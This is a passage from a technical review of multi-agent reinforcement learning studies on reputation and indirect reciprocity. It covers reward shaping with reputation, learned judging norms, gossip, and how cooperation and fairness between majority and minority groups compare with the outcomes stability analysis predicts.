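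However, introspection can encourage cooperation even without reputations. Anastassacos and colleagues compare it to assortative matching, in which agents meet their own type more often than chance. If an agent meets its own type with probability w, cooperating is the better choice whenever wb > c, which at b = 5 means a w above 0.2. The weights that worked best were three or four times as large. A high cooperation rate under this reward is therefore weaker evidence that agents have learned the value of a good label than their frequent use of conditional strategies.

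### Reputation as a reward

In the experiments with imposed norms, a label gives an agent information about its partner. Lin and colleagues distinguish this use of reputation from methods that rescale an agent's reward according to its own reputation. A program can also use reputation to control how an agent learns, for instance by changing how often it explores.

Three studies from 2026 use reputation in these other ways. Each places Q-learners on a square grid, where they play a prisoner's dilemma with their four nearest neighbours and take the same action towards all four. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation and defecting lowers it. None of the studies includes a partner's reputation in the agent's state. The agents' cooperation is therefore not indirect reciprocity, because they do not choose whom to help based on reputation.

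Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, put reputation directly into the reward. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator earns T, which lies between 1 and 2, and every other outcome pays 0. Unlike a donor in the donation game, a cooperator facing a defector loses nothing compared with defecting. Reputation runs from 0 to 100 and changes by one point per round. The reward is

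(1 − β) × payoff + β × own reputation,

with both parts scaled to run from 0 to 1. The agent's state contains only its own last action.

Cooperation increased with β at every value of T that Du and colleagues tested. The reward partly explains this. Away from the ends of the reputation scale, cooperating instead of defecting leaves an agent's reputation two points higher, which adds 0.02β to its reward. With T = 1.05 and four cooperating neighbours, defecting adds about 0.048(1 − β) through the game. Cooperating therefore gives a higher immediate reward when β exceeds about 0.7, even among the neighbours who are easiest to exploit. At lower values of β, cooperating can still be worthwhile because a higher reputation adds to the reward in later rounds.

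Du and colleagues found that reputation no longer helped when the learning rate was extremely small or the discount factor was very close to 1. In indirect reciprocity under the leading eight norms, by contrast, a discount factor close to 1 makes the condition for stable cooperation easier to satisfy. Du and colleagues suggest that in their model, distant expected rewards obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation.

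### Reputation as a control on learning

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, used reputation to set the exploration rate as well. Their 200 × 200 grid used the same kind of game as Du and colleagues' study, and again each agent's state was its own last action. An agent with reputation Rᵢ explored at the rate

εᵢ = ε₀ raised to the power 1 + tanh[η(Rᵢ − R̄) / 100],

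where ε₀ is the baseline rate and R̄ is the average reputation of its neighbours. The parameter η sets the direction and strength of the effect. With ε₀ = 0.02 and η = 1, an agent with reputation 0 among neighbours with reputation 100 explores at a rate of about 39%. With the reputations reversed, the rate is about 0.1%.

Li and colleagues also scored cooperation and defection unevenly. With their parameter δ set to 3, an agent below the midpoint of the reputation scale gained three points for cooperating and lost one for defecting, while an agent at or above the midpoint gained one and lost three. Directing exploration towards agents with low reputations and uneven scoring each increased cooperation, and combining them increased it further.

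In most of these runs, reputation was also part of the reward, with a weight θ. At θ = 1, almost everyone cooperated. At intermediate weights, cooperation fell as T rose and levelled off at about 60%, with cooperators and defectors alternating in a chessboard pattern. Li and colleagues explain the pattern by calculating how many cooperating neighbours an agent needs before defecting brings the higher immediate reward. With θ = 0.6, δ = 3 and T = 1.5, the threshold is 0.72, so an agent prefers to cooperate if none of its neighbours do and to defect if at least one does. At θ = 0.9, the threshold rises to 4.32, which is more neighbours than an agent has, so cooperating always brings the higher immediate reward.

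The chessboard pattern is the opposite of what indirect reciprocity would predict. At θ = 0.6, about 97% of a cooperator's neighbours were defectors, while about 95% of a defector's neighbours were cooperators. Most of the help therefore went to defectors with low reputations. Agents with high reputations received hardly any, so a good reputation was valuable only because the program counted it as reward.

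Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with θ = 0, so the reward contained only game payoffs. Cooperation was still higher when agents with low reputations explored more, and lower when they explored less. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that reputation can increase cooperation without being part of the reward. Some of the effect may come directly from the random choices agents make when exploring. In the extreme case above, a defector that explores at 39% cooperates in about 20% of its choices without having learned to prefer cooperation, while a cooperator that explores at 0.1% almost never defects by accident. Examining the greedy strategies in these runs would help separate this effect from learning.

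*Emergence of cooperation* gives reputation a less direct role. Each agent sees how many cooperators are among itself and its four neighbours. The neighbours' average reputation determines how much of the agent's reward comes from their payoffs instead of its own. Helping costs c and gives the neighbour 1 + c. All runs could reach full cooperation with c up to 0.42, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 3.4. Somewhat above that cost, the population switched abruptly to defection. At c = 0.47, some runs reached about 80% cooperation and others ended in complete defection.

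The reward again shows why cooperation can spread. Helping lowers the agent's own average payoff by c, which counts with weight 1 − r. It also raises the neighbours' average payoff by (1 + c)/4, because each neighbour receives help in one of its four games, and this gain counts with weight r. Cooperating therefore brings the higher reward when

r > 4c / (1 + 5c).

At c = 0.42, the average reputation nearby must exceed 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clusters of cooperators have high reputations, so agents at their edges have a reason to join them. If a cluster is too small to survive its early contact with defectors, the whole population can collapse into defection.

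The study concludes that reputation can promote cooperation without directly rewarding it, which is accurate in that agents receive no bonus for cooperating. But in a reputable neighbourhood, the program rewards an agent for another agent's payoffs. At r = 1, the agent's own payoff doesn't count, and cooperating always brings the higher reward.

### How much the designer has built in

One objection to these methods is that they build in the cooperation they are meant to explain. Du and colleagues use a Q-learner that maximizes a reward which, when β = 1, depends only on a score that rises with cooperation. The learner then no longer faces a dilemma, even though the payoff matrix is the same and they emphasize that their method leaves the game and the network unchanged. A milder version of the objection applies to the introspective reward, which could make cooperation worthwhile without labels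 at the weights used.

Designers often do control rewards. A company that trains all the agents in a warehouse or a simulated market can choose what they learn from, and it has no reason to restrict itself to the payoffs of the underlying game. It cares less about whether the reward includes a cooperative motive than about whether the agents learn to cooperate reliably. Du and colleagues' results are useful to such a company because they show which weights and learning rates work. They apply much less to independent owners, each of whom would gain by training an agent on its own payoffs.

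Seed agents require less control, because the designer has to fix the behaviour of only some members and can leave everybody else's rewards alone. The learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' seeding experiment received ordinary game payoffs, so their conditional strategies are evidence that they had learned what a good label would bring them.

The methods also differ in whether the support should need to stay in place. If all the learners have become discriminators under stern judging, each would still be surrounded by other discriminators after the seeds were removed, so helping good partners would remain the better choice. The same holds after removing an introspective reward, if the agents agree on the labels. But in Du and colleagues' model, setting β back to zero would restore payoffs under which they found little cooperation. Withdrawing the support after training would test these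 predictions.

A designer who controls every reward may not control every agent that joins later. If an outsider that always defects joined Du and colleagues' population at β = 1, its neighbours would keep cooperating, because neither its actions nor its reputation affects their rewards. The outsider would collect the highest payoff available in every game. Discriminators, by contrast, would refuse to help it once it had a bad label.

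## When agents also learn how to judge each other

In the experiments so far, a single fixed norm determined everyone's label, and the agents had to learn only how to respond. Without an authority to apply a norm, they must also learn when to call each other good or bad. Xu, García and Handfield (2019) studied this problem using evolutionary game theory in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*. Two common explanations for why cooperation fails are that rating others takes effort and that agents can easily shed a bad reputation. Xu and colleagues concluded that even without these obstacles, cooperation would probably require additional mechanisms or limits on the norms that agents can use.

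Anastassacos and colleagues tested the decentralised case with Q-learners. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent gave both players new labels and earned no reward for doing so. This judge saw each player's action and the label of that player's partner, so it had four cases to learn. Its choices in those cases amounted to one of the 16 norms, so each agent could end up with any of 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of norm and strategy.

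### Why judging is hard to learn

Suppose agent J labels agent K. The label changes how others treat K but not how they treat J, so J can benefit only indirectly. If K learns over many encounters that helping earns a good label, K may later help J. This benefit comes through changes in K's table, while J's own update extends only one state ahead.

Anastassacos and colleagues do not spell out how agents update their values for judging. Suppose a judgement counts as an action with no reward, followed by the judge's next game. In a group of ten, J meets K in the next round with probability 1/9, and only then does K's new label appear in J's state. The difference in value between labelling K good and labelling K bad is then

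(γ/9) × [V(good partner) − V(bad partner)],

where V is the value to J of facing a partner with that label. Nothing in this expression depends on what K did. The difference is the same in all four cases, so J would learn to give everyone the same label. If the other agents are discriminators and judge by stern judging, J is better off by c with a bad partner, because it can refuse to help and still keep its good label. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, calling everyone bad is worth 0.11 more to J than calling everyone good. This is tiny compared with the 3.95 that an agent gains by helping a good partner at b = 5, and it points towards a norm that makes labels useless.

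Lin and colleagues observed a similar collapse, although their method calculates how an action or judgement affects other agents. In their game, the recipient judges the donor. When no two agents could meet again, the training signal for the learner's judgements shrank fivefold and those judgements became constant, while its donations still depended on reputations.

Judging and acting also depend on each other. Let x be the net share of partners who discriminate, and let j be the increase in an agent's chance of a good label when it helps a good partner instead of refusing. The value gap between helping and refusing a good partner is γxjb − c. At b = 5 and c = 1, helping has the higher value only if xj exceeds 0.202. Even if x is 0.5, j must exceed 0.404. When agents start with random norms and strategies, x and j are both close to zero on average, and helping is as likely to get a bad label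 as a good one.

The agents therefore first learn that refusing to help gives them a higher payoff. Once nearly everyone defects regardless of labels, judges have no reason to prefer one label over the other. They also rarely see anyone help, except when an agent explores. If a few agents then start to discriminate by label, they gain nothing, because their own labels don't reflect what they do.

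### The decentralised experiment

Without help, Anastassacos and colleagues' agents quickly settled on unconditional defection. When seed agents that always discriminated made up half the population, only 30% of the learners' actions were cooperative. Adding an introspective reward of 0.6 raised cooperation to 80%. When stern judging was imposed, far fewer seeds had been enough for cooperation: 20% of the population on their own, or 5% with introspection.

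In the runs with 80% cooperation, the agents settled on image scoring with the discriminator strategy about 75% of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues describe this combination as a stable equilibrium that rewards cooperators and punishes defectors. They say it succeeds because a label under image scoring depends only on the agent's own action, so agents are not held responsible for their partners' reputations.

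Image scoring could be easier to establish because a judge can apply it before existing labels mean anything. It is no simpler to store, since a judging table has four entries under any norm. Suppose half of all labels are good at random. Under stern judging, an agent that always helps and an agent that always refuses would each be labelled good half the time. Under image scoring, the first would always be labelled good and the second always bad. Stern judging can distinguish the two agents only after other judges have made the partners' labels informative.

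Agents also don't need to agree on a whole norm before they benefit from helping a good partner. Under image scoring, stern judging, simple standing and shunning, helping a good partner is good and refusing to help one is bad, so the incentive is the same whatever mixture of these norms the judges use. The norms differ only in how they judge an agent's treatment of a bad partner.

However, the theory of image scoring conflicts with the claim of stability. As shown earlier, a learner among discriminators gains as much by helping a bad partner as by helping a good one, so it has no lasting reason to refuse bad partners. Introspection does not change this, because it reduces the weight of the cost but also adds the payoff that a discriminator with a good label would earn against itself. The calculated advantage of helping a bad partner over refusing is still about 3.95, whether 0.6 is the weight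 on introspection or on the actual payoff.

Learners would still do best to help everyone if 75% of judgements followed image scoring and the rest followed stern judging. Refusing bad partners would benefit them only if image scoring's share fell below about 60%.

The cooperation rate is also too high for a population that uses only image scoring and the discriminator strategy. With exploration at 0.1, such a population would help in half its encounters, because each refusal of a bad partner creates another bad label. The rate would rise to 80% if about a sixth of the agents helped unconditionally, or to about 81% if a quarter of the judgements followed stern judging, which gives discriminators a good label for refusing bad partners. These figures don't account for mistakes by judges, but the less common norms and strategies probably contributed to the result.

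The seeds probably contributed in several ways. They made up half the population and always rewarded the label 1, so labels kept affecting behaviour and their meaning could not drift. They also helped some partners and refused others, which gave judges both kinds of action to evaluate. But without introspection, a population with half its agents seeded still cooperated little, which suggests that the learners' judgements were too unreliable to make helping worthwhile.

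Anastassacos and colleagues do not say how the seeds judged others, or whether the 75% includes them. If the seeds applied a fixed norm, about half of all judgements would have followed a norm that the designers chose. The experiment would then show that learners can adopt an existing norm, which is easier than creating one. Runs in which the seeds act but never judge would show whether the learners adopted a norm or created it.

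### LR2: learning from the effects of a judgement

Ren and colleagues give judges the feedback that the Q-learners lacked. In their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), each agent has two small neural networks. The dilemma policy chooses whether to cooperate, and the evaluation policy rates the agent's neighbours. An agent's reputation runs from 0 to 1 and is a running average of its neighbours' ratings. The program multiplies the agent's game payoff by

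β + (1 − β) × reputation

before the agent learns from it. A bad reputation therefore makes the same payoff less rewarding, while at β = 1 reputation has no effect on the reward.

Training alternates between the two policies. The agents first play and update their dilemma policies using the rescaled rewards. They then play again, and each agent updates its evaluation policy based on how well it now does against each neighbour, compared with its neighbours on average. If a rating leads a neighbour to cooperate more, the agent that gave the rating benefits. To credit the rating for this benefit, the method traces its effect through the neighbour's learning step, which ordinary Q-learning does not do. A penalty also discourages an agent from rating a neighbour differently from how others rate it.

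The published formula for the evaluation reward adds up the differences between each neighbour's payoff contribution and the average contribution, but that sum is always zero. The program presumably uses the difference for each neighbour separately.

Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a square grid, where each played with its four nearest neighbours and took the same action towards all of them. The researchers trained the agents for 10,000 episodes of 20 rounds and repeated each experiment five times. Agents got 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got T and the cooperator it exploited got S. The researchers compared LR2 with two baselines, D-D and IPPO. D-D agents saw their neighbours' past actions but had no reputations. IPPO agents learned to rate each other and could see reputations, but β was 1, so reputations did not affect their rewards.

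Two of the settings are equivalent to donation games. In the first, T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, so b is 1.1, c is 0.1, and b/c is 11. In the second, T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, so b/c is about 4.3.

| Method | Cooperation at b/c = 11 | Cooperation at b/c ≈ 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| D-D | 0% | 0% |
| IPPO | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

The IPPO result at the higher ratio is the best evidence here that learned reputations can support cooperation by providing information alone. At the lower ratio, cooperation depended on the rescaled reward.

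The size of that effect follows from the reward formula. In runs with T between 1.30 and 1.37, cooperators had an average reputation of about 0.75 even at the highest T, while defectors stayed below 0.1. If an agent's neighbours all cooperate and a defector's reputation is zero, cooperating earns a higher reward than defecting when T is below 1 + 0.75(1 − β)/β. This threshold is 1.5 at β = 0.6 but only 1.32 at β = 0.7. In Ren and colleagues' tests at T = 1.33, between these two thresholds, raising β from 0.6 to 0.7 cut cooperation from 55% to 4%. As with other methods that put reputation into the reward, much of the incentive to cooperate is programmed in.

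The reputations of cooperators and defectors resemble what image scoring would produce, but they do not show which norm the agents learned. Ren and colleagues report average reputations by action, without separating cases in which the other neighbours had good or bad reputations. An agent also takes the same action towards all four neighbours, so it cannot refuse a bad neighbour while helping a good one. The agents could therefore be making some allowance for justified refusals that cannot be seen in the averages.

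Ren and colleagues also imposed four standard norms in the same kind of environment. The figures below are average cooperation levels.

| How agents got their reputations | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Shunning | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
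| Stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned ratings did almost exactly as well as image scoring, which further suggests that the two were similar. Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently outperformed the imposed norms, but simple standing produced more cooperation than LR2 at T = 1.35 and T = 1.37.

Stern judging's failure here is weak evidence about its value in a donation game where agents choose whom to help. On the grid, a defector among badly rated neighbours earns a good reputation under stern judging, because defecting against badly rated agents counts as good, and that reputation then increases the defector's reward. Image scoring always gives defectors a bad reputation, which suits a system that uses reputation to scale rewards.

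With LR2 at T = 1.30, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of the agents ignored reputation in their rewards, and to zero when 30% did. With eight neighbours instead of four, cooperation was only 1%. Learning to judge in this way thus seems to require small neighbourhoods and adoption by nearly all agents.

### Why disagreement harms stern judging

LR2 combines neighbours' ratings into a single reputation. Disagreement can do more damage when each agent instead acts on its own opinions, particularly under stern judging.

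Suppose two observers who use stern judging watch a donor and disagree about whether the recipient is good. If the donor helps, the observer who thinks the recipient is good judges the donor good, and the other judges the donor bad. If the donor refuses, each observer makes the opposite judgment. Either way, they now disagree about the donor too.

When observers disagree about a recipient's reputation, the norm determines whether they also disagree about the donor. Under simple standing, they all judge a donor who helps as good, so they disagree only if the donor refuses. Under shunning, they all judge a donor who refuses as bad, so they disagree only if the donor helps. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so their disagreement about the recipient doesn't affect how they judge the donor.

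A short calculation shows how far disagreement spreads under stern judging. Let D be the chance that two observers disagree about an agent, and let h be the chance that exactly one of them makes an error in a given judgement. If they agree about the recipient, they disagree about the donor with probability h. If they disagree about the recipient, they disagree about the donor with probability 1 − h. After each agent has had one new judgement,

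D(new) = (1 − D)h + D(1 − h).

D settles at 1/2 for any error rate above zero, unless observers are always wrong. If 1% of judgements are wrong, h is about 2%, and D rises from zero to 1/4 after about 17 judgements of each agent. Under image scoring, D stays at about 2%. Under simple standing, it would be about 4% if donors refused half the recipients about whom the observers disagreed.

When D reaches 1/2 among discriminators, one agent's opinion of a recipient doesn't help predict another's. Whether a donor helps or refuses somebody it considers good, half the observers then see the donor as good and half as bad. The value gap for helping falls to −c, so the incentive to cooperate disappears. Stern judging is effective with public labels because it allows only one correct action toward each kind of partner, but here the same feature makes every difference of opinion spread.

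Disagreement spread by private opinions of the recipient can't explain why the learners in the 2021 experiment favoured image scoring. Their judges could apply different norms, but the resulting labels were public.

### Learners with private opinions and gossip

Agents can reduce disagreement by exchanging opinions. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites a theoretical result that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are statistically independent. Gossip makes opinions less independent, but it can also spread a wrong one.

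Wu and Silva trained 15 deep Q-learners, which use neural networks to estimate the value of actions, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the agents were randomly split into groups of five, and each took one action towards the rest of its group. Under a fixed rule, agents judged cooperation as good and defection against a cooperating observer as bad, but did not judge defection against a defecting observer. Each agent then averaged its opinions with those of agents within a set distance. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while those without learned to defect. Changing the distance over which agents shared opinions made little difference.

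Wu and Silva suggest that agents learned enough by direct observation, since each saw four others per round, but the reward could also explain the result. The program added each agent's own reputation, from −1 to 1, to its payoff, and calculated that reputation from the whole population's opinions, however far gossip could travel. Defecting increased the game payoff by 1 per round, while moving from the worst reputation to the best added 2. The result therefore shows that agents who did not have to learn the norm will cooperate to protect a reputation the program rewards, even when opinions start out private.

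*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attempts the harder task of learning both how to judge and how to act from game payoffs alone. Its method, COOPER, gives each agent one network that combines its opinions with its neighbours' and another that updates its opinion of a partner after they play. The agent's policy uses these opinions to choose actions, so opinions that lead to better choices increase its own payoff. This avoids much of the problem of third-party judges, whose judgements mainly help others.

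Song and colleagues also criticise LR2's reward for penalising exploited cooperators more when they have better reputations. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets a negative payoff. With β = 0.5, the reward counts this loss in full if the agent's reputation is 1, but only half of it if the reputation is 0.

In a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, ten COOPER agents reached about 73% cooperation when gossip travelled through a network with a few highly connected members. Cooperation fell to 40% with 30 agents and 34% with 60, after the same number of training steps. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip took longer to cross the larger networks. Removing the gossip network reduced cooperation, and removing the network that learned from direct interaction prevented cooperation from emerging. When agents could manipulate the opinions they shared, cooperation among ten agents fell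 to 47%.

When every agent could gossip with every other, a nonstandard norm emerged. An agent lowered its opinion of a partner by about 1 after cooperating with them and raised it by about 1 after defecting. It cooperated when its opinion was above −0.3 and defected when it was below −0.6. Two agents who start with neutral opinions therefore cooperate at their first meeting, defect at the second and cooperate again at the third.

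Song and colleagues call this policy a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In their example, an agent defects once and then returns to the rule, and its total payoff over two meetings is 0.2, the same as if it had followed the rule throughout. But under the rule as they state it, the opinion records the judge's own last action, so an agent alternates between helping and refusing whatever its partner does. A partner that always defected would receive 0.5 at every second meeting, an average of 0.25 per meeting, compared with 0.1 for following the rule.

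## Whether the learned strategy is the one the norm was meant to produce

When all of Song and colleagues' agents could gossip with one another, they settled on a rule that nobody had designed. A designer who imposes a norm, by contrast, usually intends it to produce a particular strategy, which under stern judging and simple standing is the discriminator. Learners may reach the expected level of cooperation with a different strategy, or they may all become discriminators but still share the benefits unequally.

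### Four levels of match

What agents learn can match the designer's intention at four levels.

| Level | What has to match | Example that matches at this level but not at the next |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | How often agents cooperate | Mirror discriminators under stern judging |
| Usual actions | The action in every situation that agents regularly meet | Unconditional cooperators whose partners are nearly all good |
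| Rare actions | The action in situations that seldom occur | Discriminators in two groups, under different norms within and between groups |
| Distribution | How the benefits divide between groups | |

The calculations in this section use b = 10, c = 1 and error rates of 1% unless otherwise stated. Under stern judging, mirror discriminators help in 97.1% of encounters, as often as discriminators would, but they follow the opposite rule.

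Unconditional cooperators are closer to what the norm was meant to produce. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that they act differently from discriminators only towards recipients with bad reputations, who make up about 2% of a population of discriminators.

The difference between unconditional cooperators and discriminators becomes clear when one agent that never helps joins a large population under stern judging or simple standing. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, the defector earns 9.9 among unconditional cooperators, while the others earn 8.9. Among discriminators, it has a good label only 3% of the time, so it earns about 0.3 while the others earn 8.7.

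Agents can end up with unequal payoffs even if they all take the intended action in every situation. In one case, 90% of agents belong to one group and 10% to another, and the norm is shunning for donations within a group and stern judging for donations between groups. Smit and Santos found that it can be stable there for every agent to be a discriminator, whatever the partner's group. But the larger group then earns, on average, only 85% as much as the smaller one. Bad labels spread under shunning, which applies to nine-tenths of the larger group's donations. By calculation, 84% of the larger group have good labels, compared with 98% of the smaller one.

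A learned strategy can match the designer's intent at a later level without matching it at an earlier one. When shunning applies to everybody, discriminators take the intended actions but help in only a third of encounters. Universal defection gives both groups a payoff of zero, which is enough if the designer wants only equality.

### A majority, a minority and 256 norms

Smit and Santos studied groups because many platforms show a user's ratings next to a name and a photograph. They cite research on Airbnb in which guests with distinctly African American names had a 12% lower acceptance rate. An agent that can see group membership as well as reputation may learn to use both.

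In Smit and Santos's model, a norm has two halves, one for donations within a group and one for donations between groups. Each half can be any of the 16 four-digit norms, so there are 256 norms in total. They call a norm fair if its two halves are identical and unfair otherwise. The agents' 16 strategies also depend on the partner's label and group.

They measured cooperation as the probability that the donor helps in a randomly chosen encounter, and fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. Equal payoffs give a fairness of 1.

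Before training any learners, Smit and Santos tested the stability of all 65,536 combinations of a norm (256 options), a majority strategy (16) and a minority strategy (16). They assumed infinitely large groups, with 90% of agents in the majority and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. They counted a combination as stable even if another strategy did equally well.

If the majority always defected, the minority also defected in every stable combination. The reverse did not hold, since a majority could keep cooperating while the minority defected. A short calculation explains the difference. If the other group never helps, a good label brings its holder b only when the donor comes from the holder's own group. This happens with probability p, the group's share of the population, so a good label is worth pb and helping an insider is worthwhile when

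pb > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, pb is 4.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. The result therefore depends on group sizes and the benefit of a donation. By this calculation, a minority of 10% could cooperate on its own only if b were more than ten times c, while a minority of 48% could do so with b at five times c.

Strategies that ignore group membership were stable only when the other group ignored it too. If one group treats insiders and outsiders alike, members of the other group lose by treating them differently.

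Fair norms always led to roughly equal payoffs, but not always to much cooperation. Results varied more under unfair norms. Under some, the majority helped only its own members and the minority defected, while others supported high cooperation and equal payoffs. The four best norms use either stern judging or simple standing for each half of the norm, in any combination. They all allow 97.1% cooperation with a fairness of 1, though two of them are unfair by Smit and Santos's definition.

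Smit and Santos also found it remarkable that image scoring could serve as the norm between groups, because it needs no information about an outsider's reputation. With stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, the most cooperative stable outcome had 87.5% cooperation and a fairness of 0.87. Recalculating the payoffs shows that the majority did worse than the minority.

In this outcome, majority members discriminate among themselves and help every outsider, because image scoring gives them a good label for doing so and other majority members reward that label. The minority receives this help whatever it does, so it always defects. With b = 10, a minority member earns 8.9 over a pair of turns and a majority member 7.8. (The table in Smit and Santos's appendix lists the majority's two responses the other way round, but only the assignment used here reproduces the table's figures.)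 The fairness measure cannot distinguish this outcome from one in which the minority is exploited.

Fairness can also change while behaviour stays the same. Smit and Santos lowered the benefit-to-cost ratio from 5 to 1.25 and found the same levels of cooperation in the stable combinations, but often very different fairness. In the earlier example with shunning within groups and stern judging between them, fairness falls from 0.85 at a ratio of 10 to 0.54 at 1.25. Agents give and receive help just as often, but at 1.25 the cost of helping is 80% of the benefit, so the same difference in help received makes a larger proportional difference in payoffs.

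### Which of these outcomes agents learned

Smit and Santos then replaced the infinite groups with 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority. The learning and exploration rates were both 0.1, and they ran each norm 50 times, with 250,000 interactions per run. The main comparison used a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, twice the ratio in the stability search, which should have made cooperation easier to learn.

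Their appendix compares the averages over these runs with the most cooperative stable outcome for the same norm. The table below gives nine of the 16 pairs of well-known norms.

| Norm within groups | Norm between groups | Cooperation, predicted | Cooperation, learned | Fairness, predicted | Fairness, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
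| Stern judging | Simple standing | 0.97 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Stern judging | Image scoring | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Stern judging | Shunning | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Shunning | Stern judging | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Simple standing | Stern judging | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Shunning | Shunning | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
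| Image scoring | Image scoring | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Smit writes in *Cooperation and Fairness in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), a summary of his doctoral work, that cooperation "almost universally falls" when agents adapt by Q-learning. It fell for 12 of the 16 pairs. The other four use image scoring within groups, where predicted cooperation was zero and exploration could only raise it.

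Stern judging held up best when cooperation and fairness both count, but Smit and Santos overstate how well it did. They describe stern judging and its variants as "impacted very little" by the move to learning, yet in their table stern judging loses a third of its predicted cooperation. Exploration explains only 9 of the 32 percentage points lost, because if all 50 agents had become discriminators and explored at a rate of 0.1, they would still have cooperated in about 88% of encounters. The other 23 points must come from agents that had not learned a cooperative strategy or had not agreed on one.

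The same correction changes the conclusion for shunning. A population of exploring discriminators would cooperate in only about 16% of encounters under shunning, so most of the drop from 33% to 12% could occur even if many agents had learned the intended strategy.

Simple standing gave the most surprising result. Stability analysis rates it equal to stern judging, yet learners cooperated no more under it than under image scoring. Chiva Gil's 500 learners, however, did reach cooperation under simple standing. An earlier version of this study, *Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2023), also reported that majority agents learned to help good partners under stern judging, simple standing and shunning, and failed to cooperate only under image scoring.

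The earlier experiment used nearly the same update but different settings. The learning rate was 0.01, each run had 12.5 million interactions, and b was 8. The Q-values started at about 8, more than any action earns on average. High starting values encourage agents to try both actions, because an action keeps its high value until experience lowers it.

The lower learning rate also matters under simple standing. By the earlier calculation, noise makes helping a bad partner look better than refusing in nearly 40% of readings at a learning rate of 0.1, but in only 12% with the 2023 settings. Fewer agents would therefore have drifted into helping everyone. Smit and Santos changed several settings between the two versions, so we cannot tell from the comparison which changes mattered.

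Drift of this kind is a known weakness of simple standing in small populations. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* modelled 50 agents who copied one another's strategies. Under simple standing, populations moved easily from either unconditional cooperation or the mirror discriminator to unconditional defection. Errors in carrying out or judging actions helped because they left some partners with bad reputations, which gave discriminators an advantage over unconditional cooperators.

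Exploration also helped in the related model in *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2016). Its agents explored by adopting a whole strategy at random, which under simple standing could supply enough discriminators to make a good reputation worth having. A Q-learner explores by taking one random action and then goes back to following its Q-table, so exploring doesn't turn it into a discriminator. This may be one reason why frequent exploration did not rescue simple standing in the 2024 experiment.

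Smit and Santos give another reason why what the agents learned differed from the predictions. In their stability analysis, all labels settle before anyone changes strategy, whereas their learners updated labels and Q-tables after every interaction. An agent may therefore change its behaviour while its partners still carry labels from their previous strategies.

What the population learned also depended on the agents' starting values, not only on the norm and the payoffs. In an experiment under stern judging, Smit and Santos gave some agents starting values that favoured helping good partners and refusing bad ones, regardless of group. Unlike seed agents, these agents could still learn a different strategy. At lower benefit-to-cost ratios, the population was less likely to reach cooperation, and the outcome depended strongly on how many agents started with these values.

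### The strategies behind the averages

Smit and Santos examined their agents' greedy strategies and report that stern judging guided agents "relatively consistently" to one of two strategies, Disc or pDisc, and that both led to high cooperation. Disc is the discriminator strategy, but they do not define pDisc.

In two earlier papers that Santos co-wrote, including *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, pDISC stands for "paradoxical discriminator", another name for the mirror discriminator. The results fit this reading, since the mirror discriminator and the discriminator are the only strategies based on labels alone that sustain high cooperation under stern judging. Peña and colleagues instead use PDISC for a strategy that helps good partners when its own label is good, and *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) uses pDISC for discriminators who sometimes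 judge others by their group.

Researchers should have expected both strategies to appear. In the 2016 model with 50 agents, populations under stern judging spent about half their time as discriminators and half as mirror discriminators. Santos and colleagues point out that many analyses consider only the three strategies other than the mirror discriminator. Such an analysis would predict the right cooperation rate for stern judging but miss one of the two strategies by which a population can achieve it.

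Runs that used stern judging within groups and simple standing between them fell into three patterns. This combined norm produced nearly as much cooperation as stern judging alone, but fairness fell from 0.91 to 0.54.

The mirror discriminator is a likely explanation, based on the rules of the model. Suppose the majority settles on helping insiders labelled bad. A majority member is then better off with a bad label, because its own group would not help it if it had a good one. When it meets a good outsider, refusing saves the cost of helping and, under simple standing, also earns it a bad label. When it meets a bad outsider, it gets a good label whether it helps or refuses, so it again does best to refuse. The majority therefore helps only its own bad members. The minority gains nothing from any label and is too small to cooperate alone, so it defects.

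With exploration at 0.1, such a population would cooperate in about 71% of encounters, but the minority would earn only about 6% as much as the majority. The majority in this outcome helps only bad insiders, a strategy common enough for Smit and Santos to label in their figure, though the figure covers several norms.

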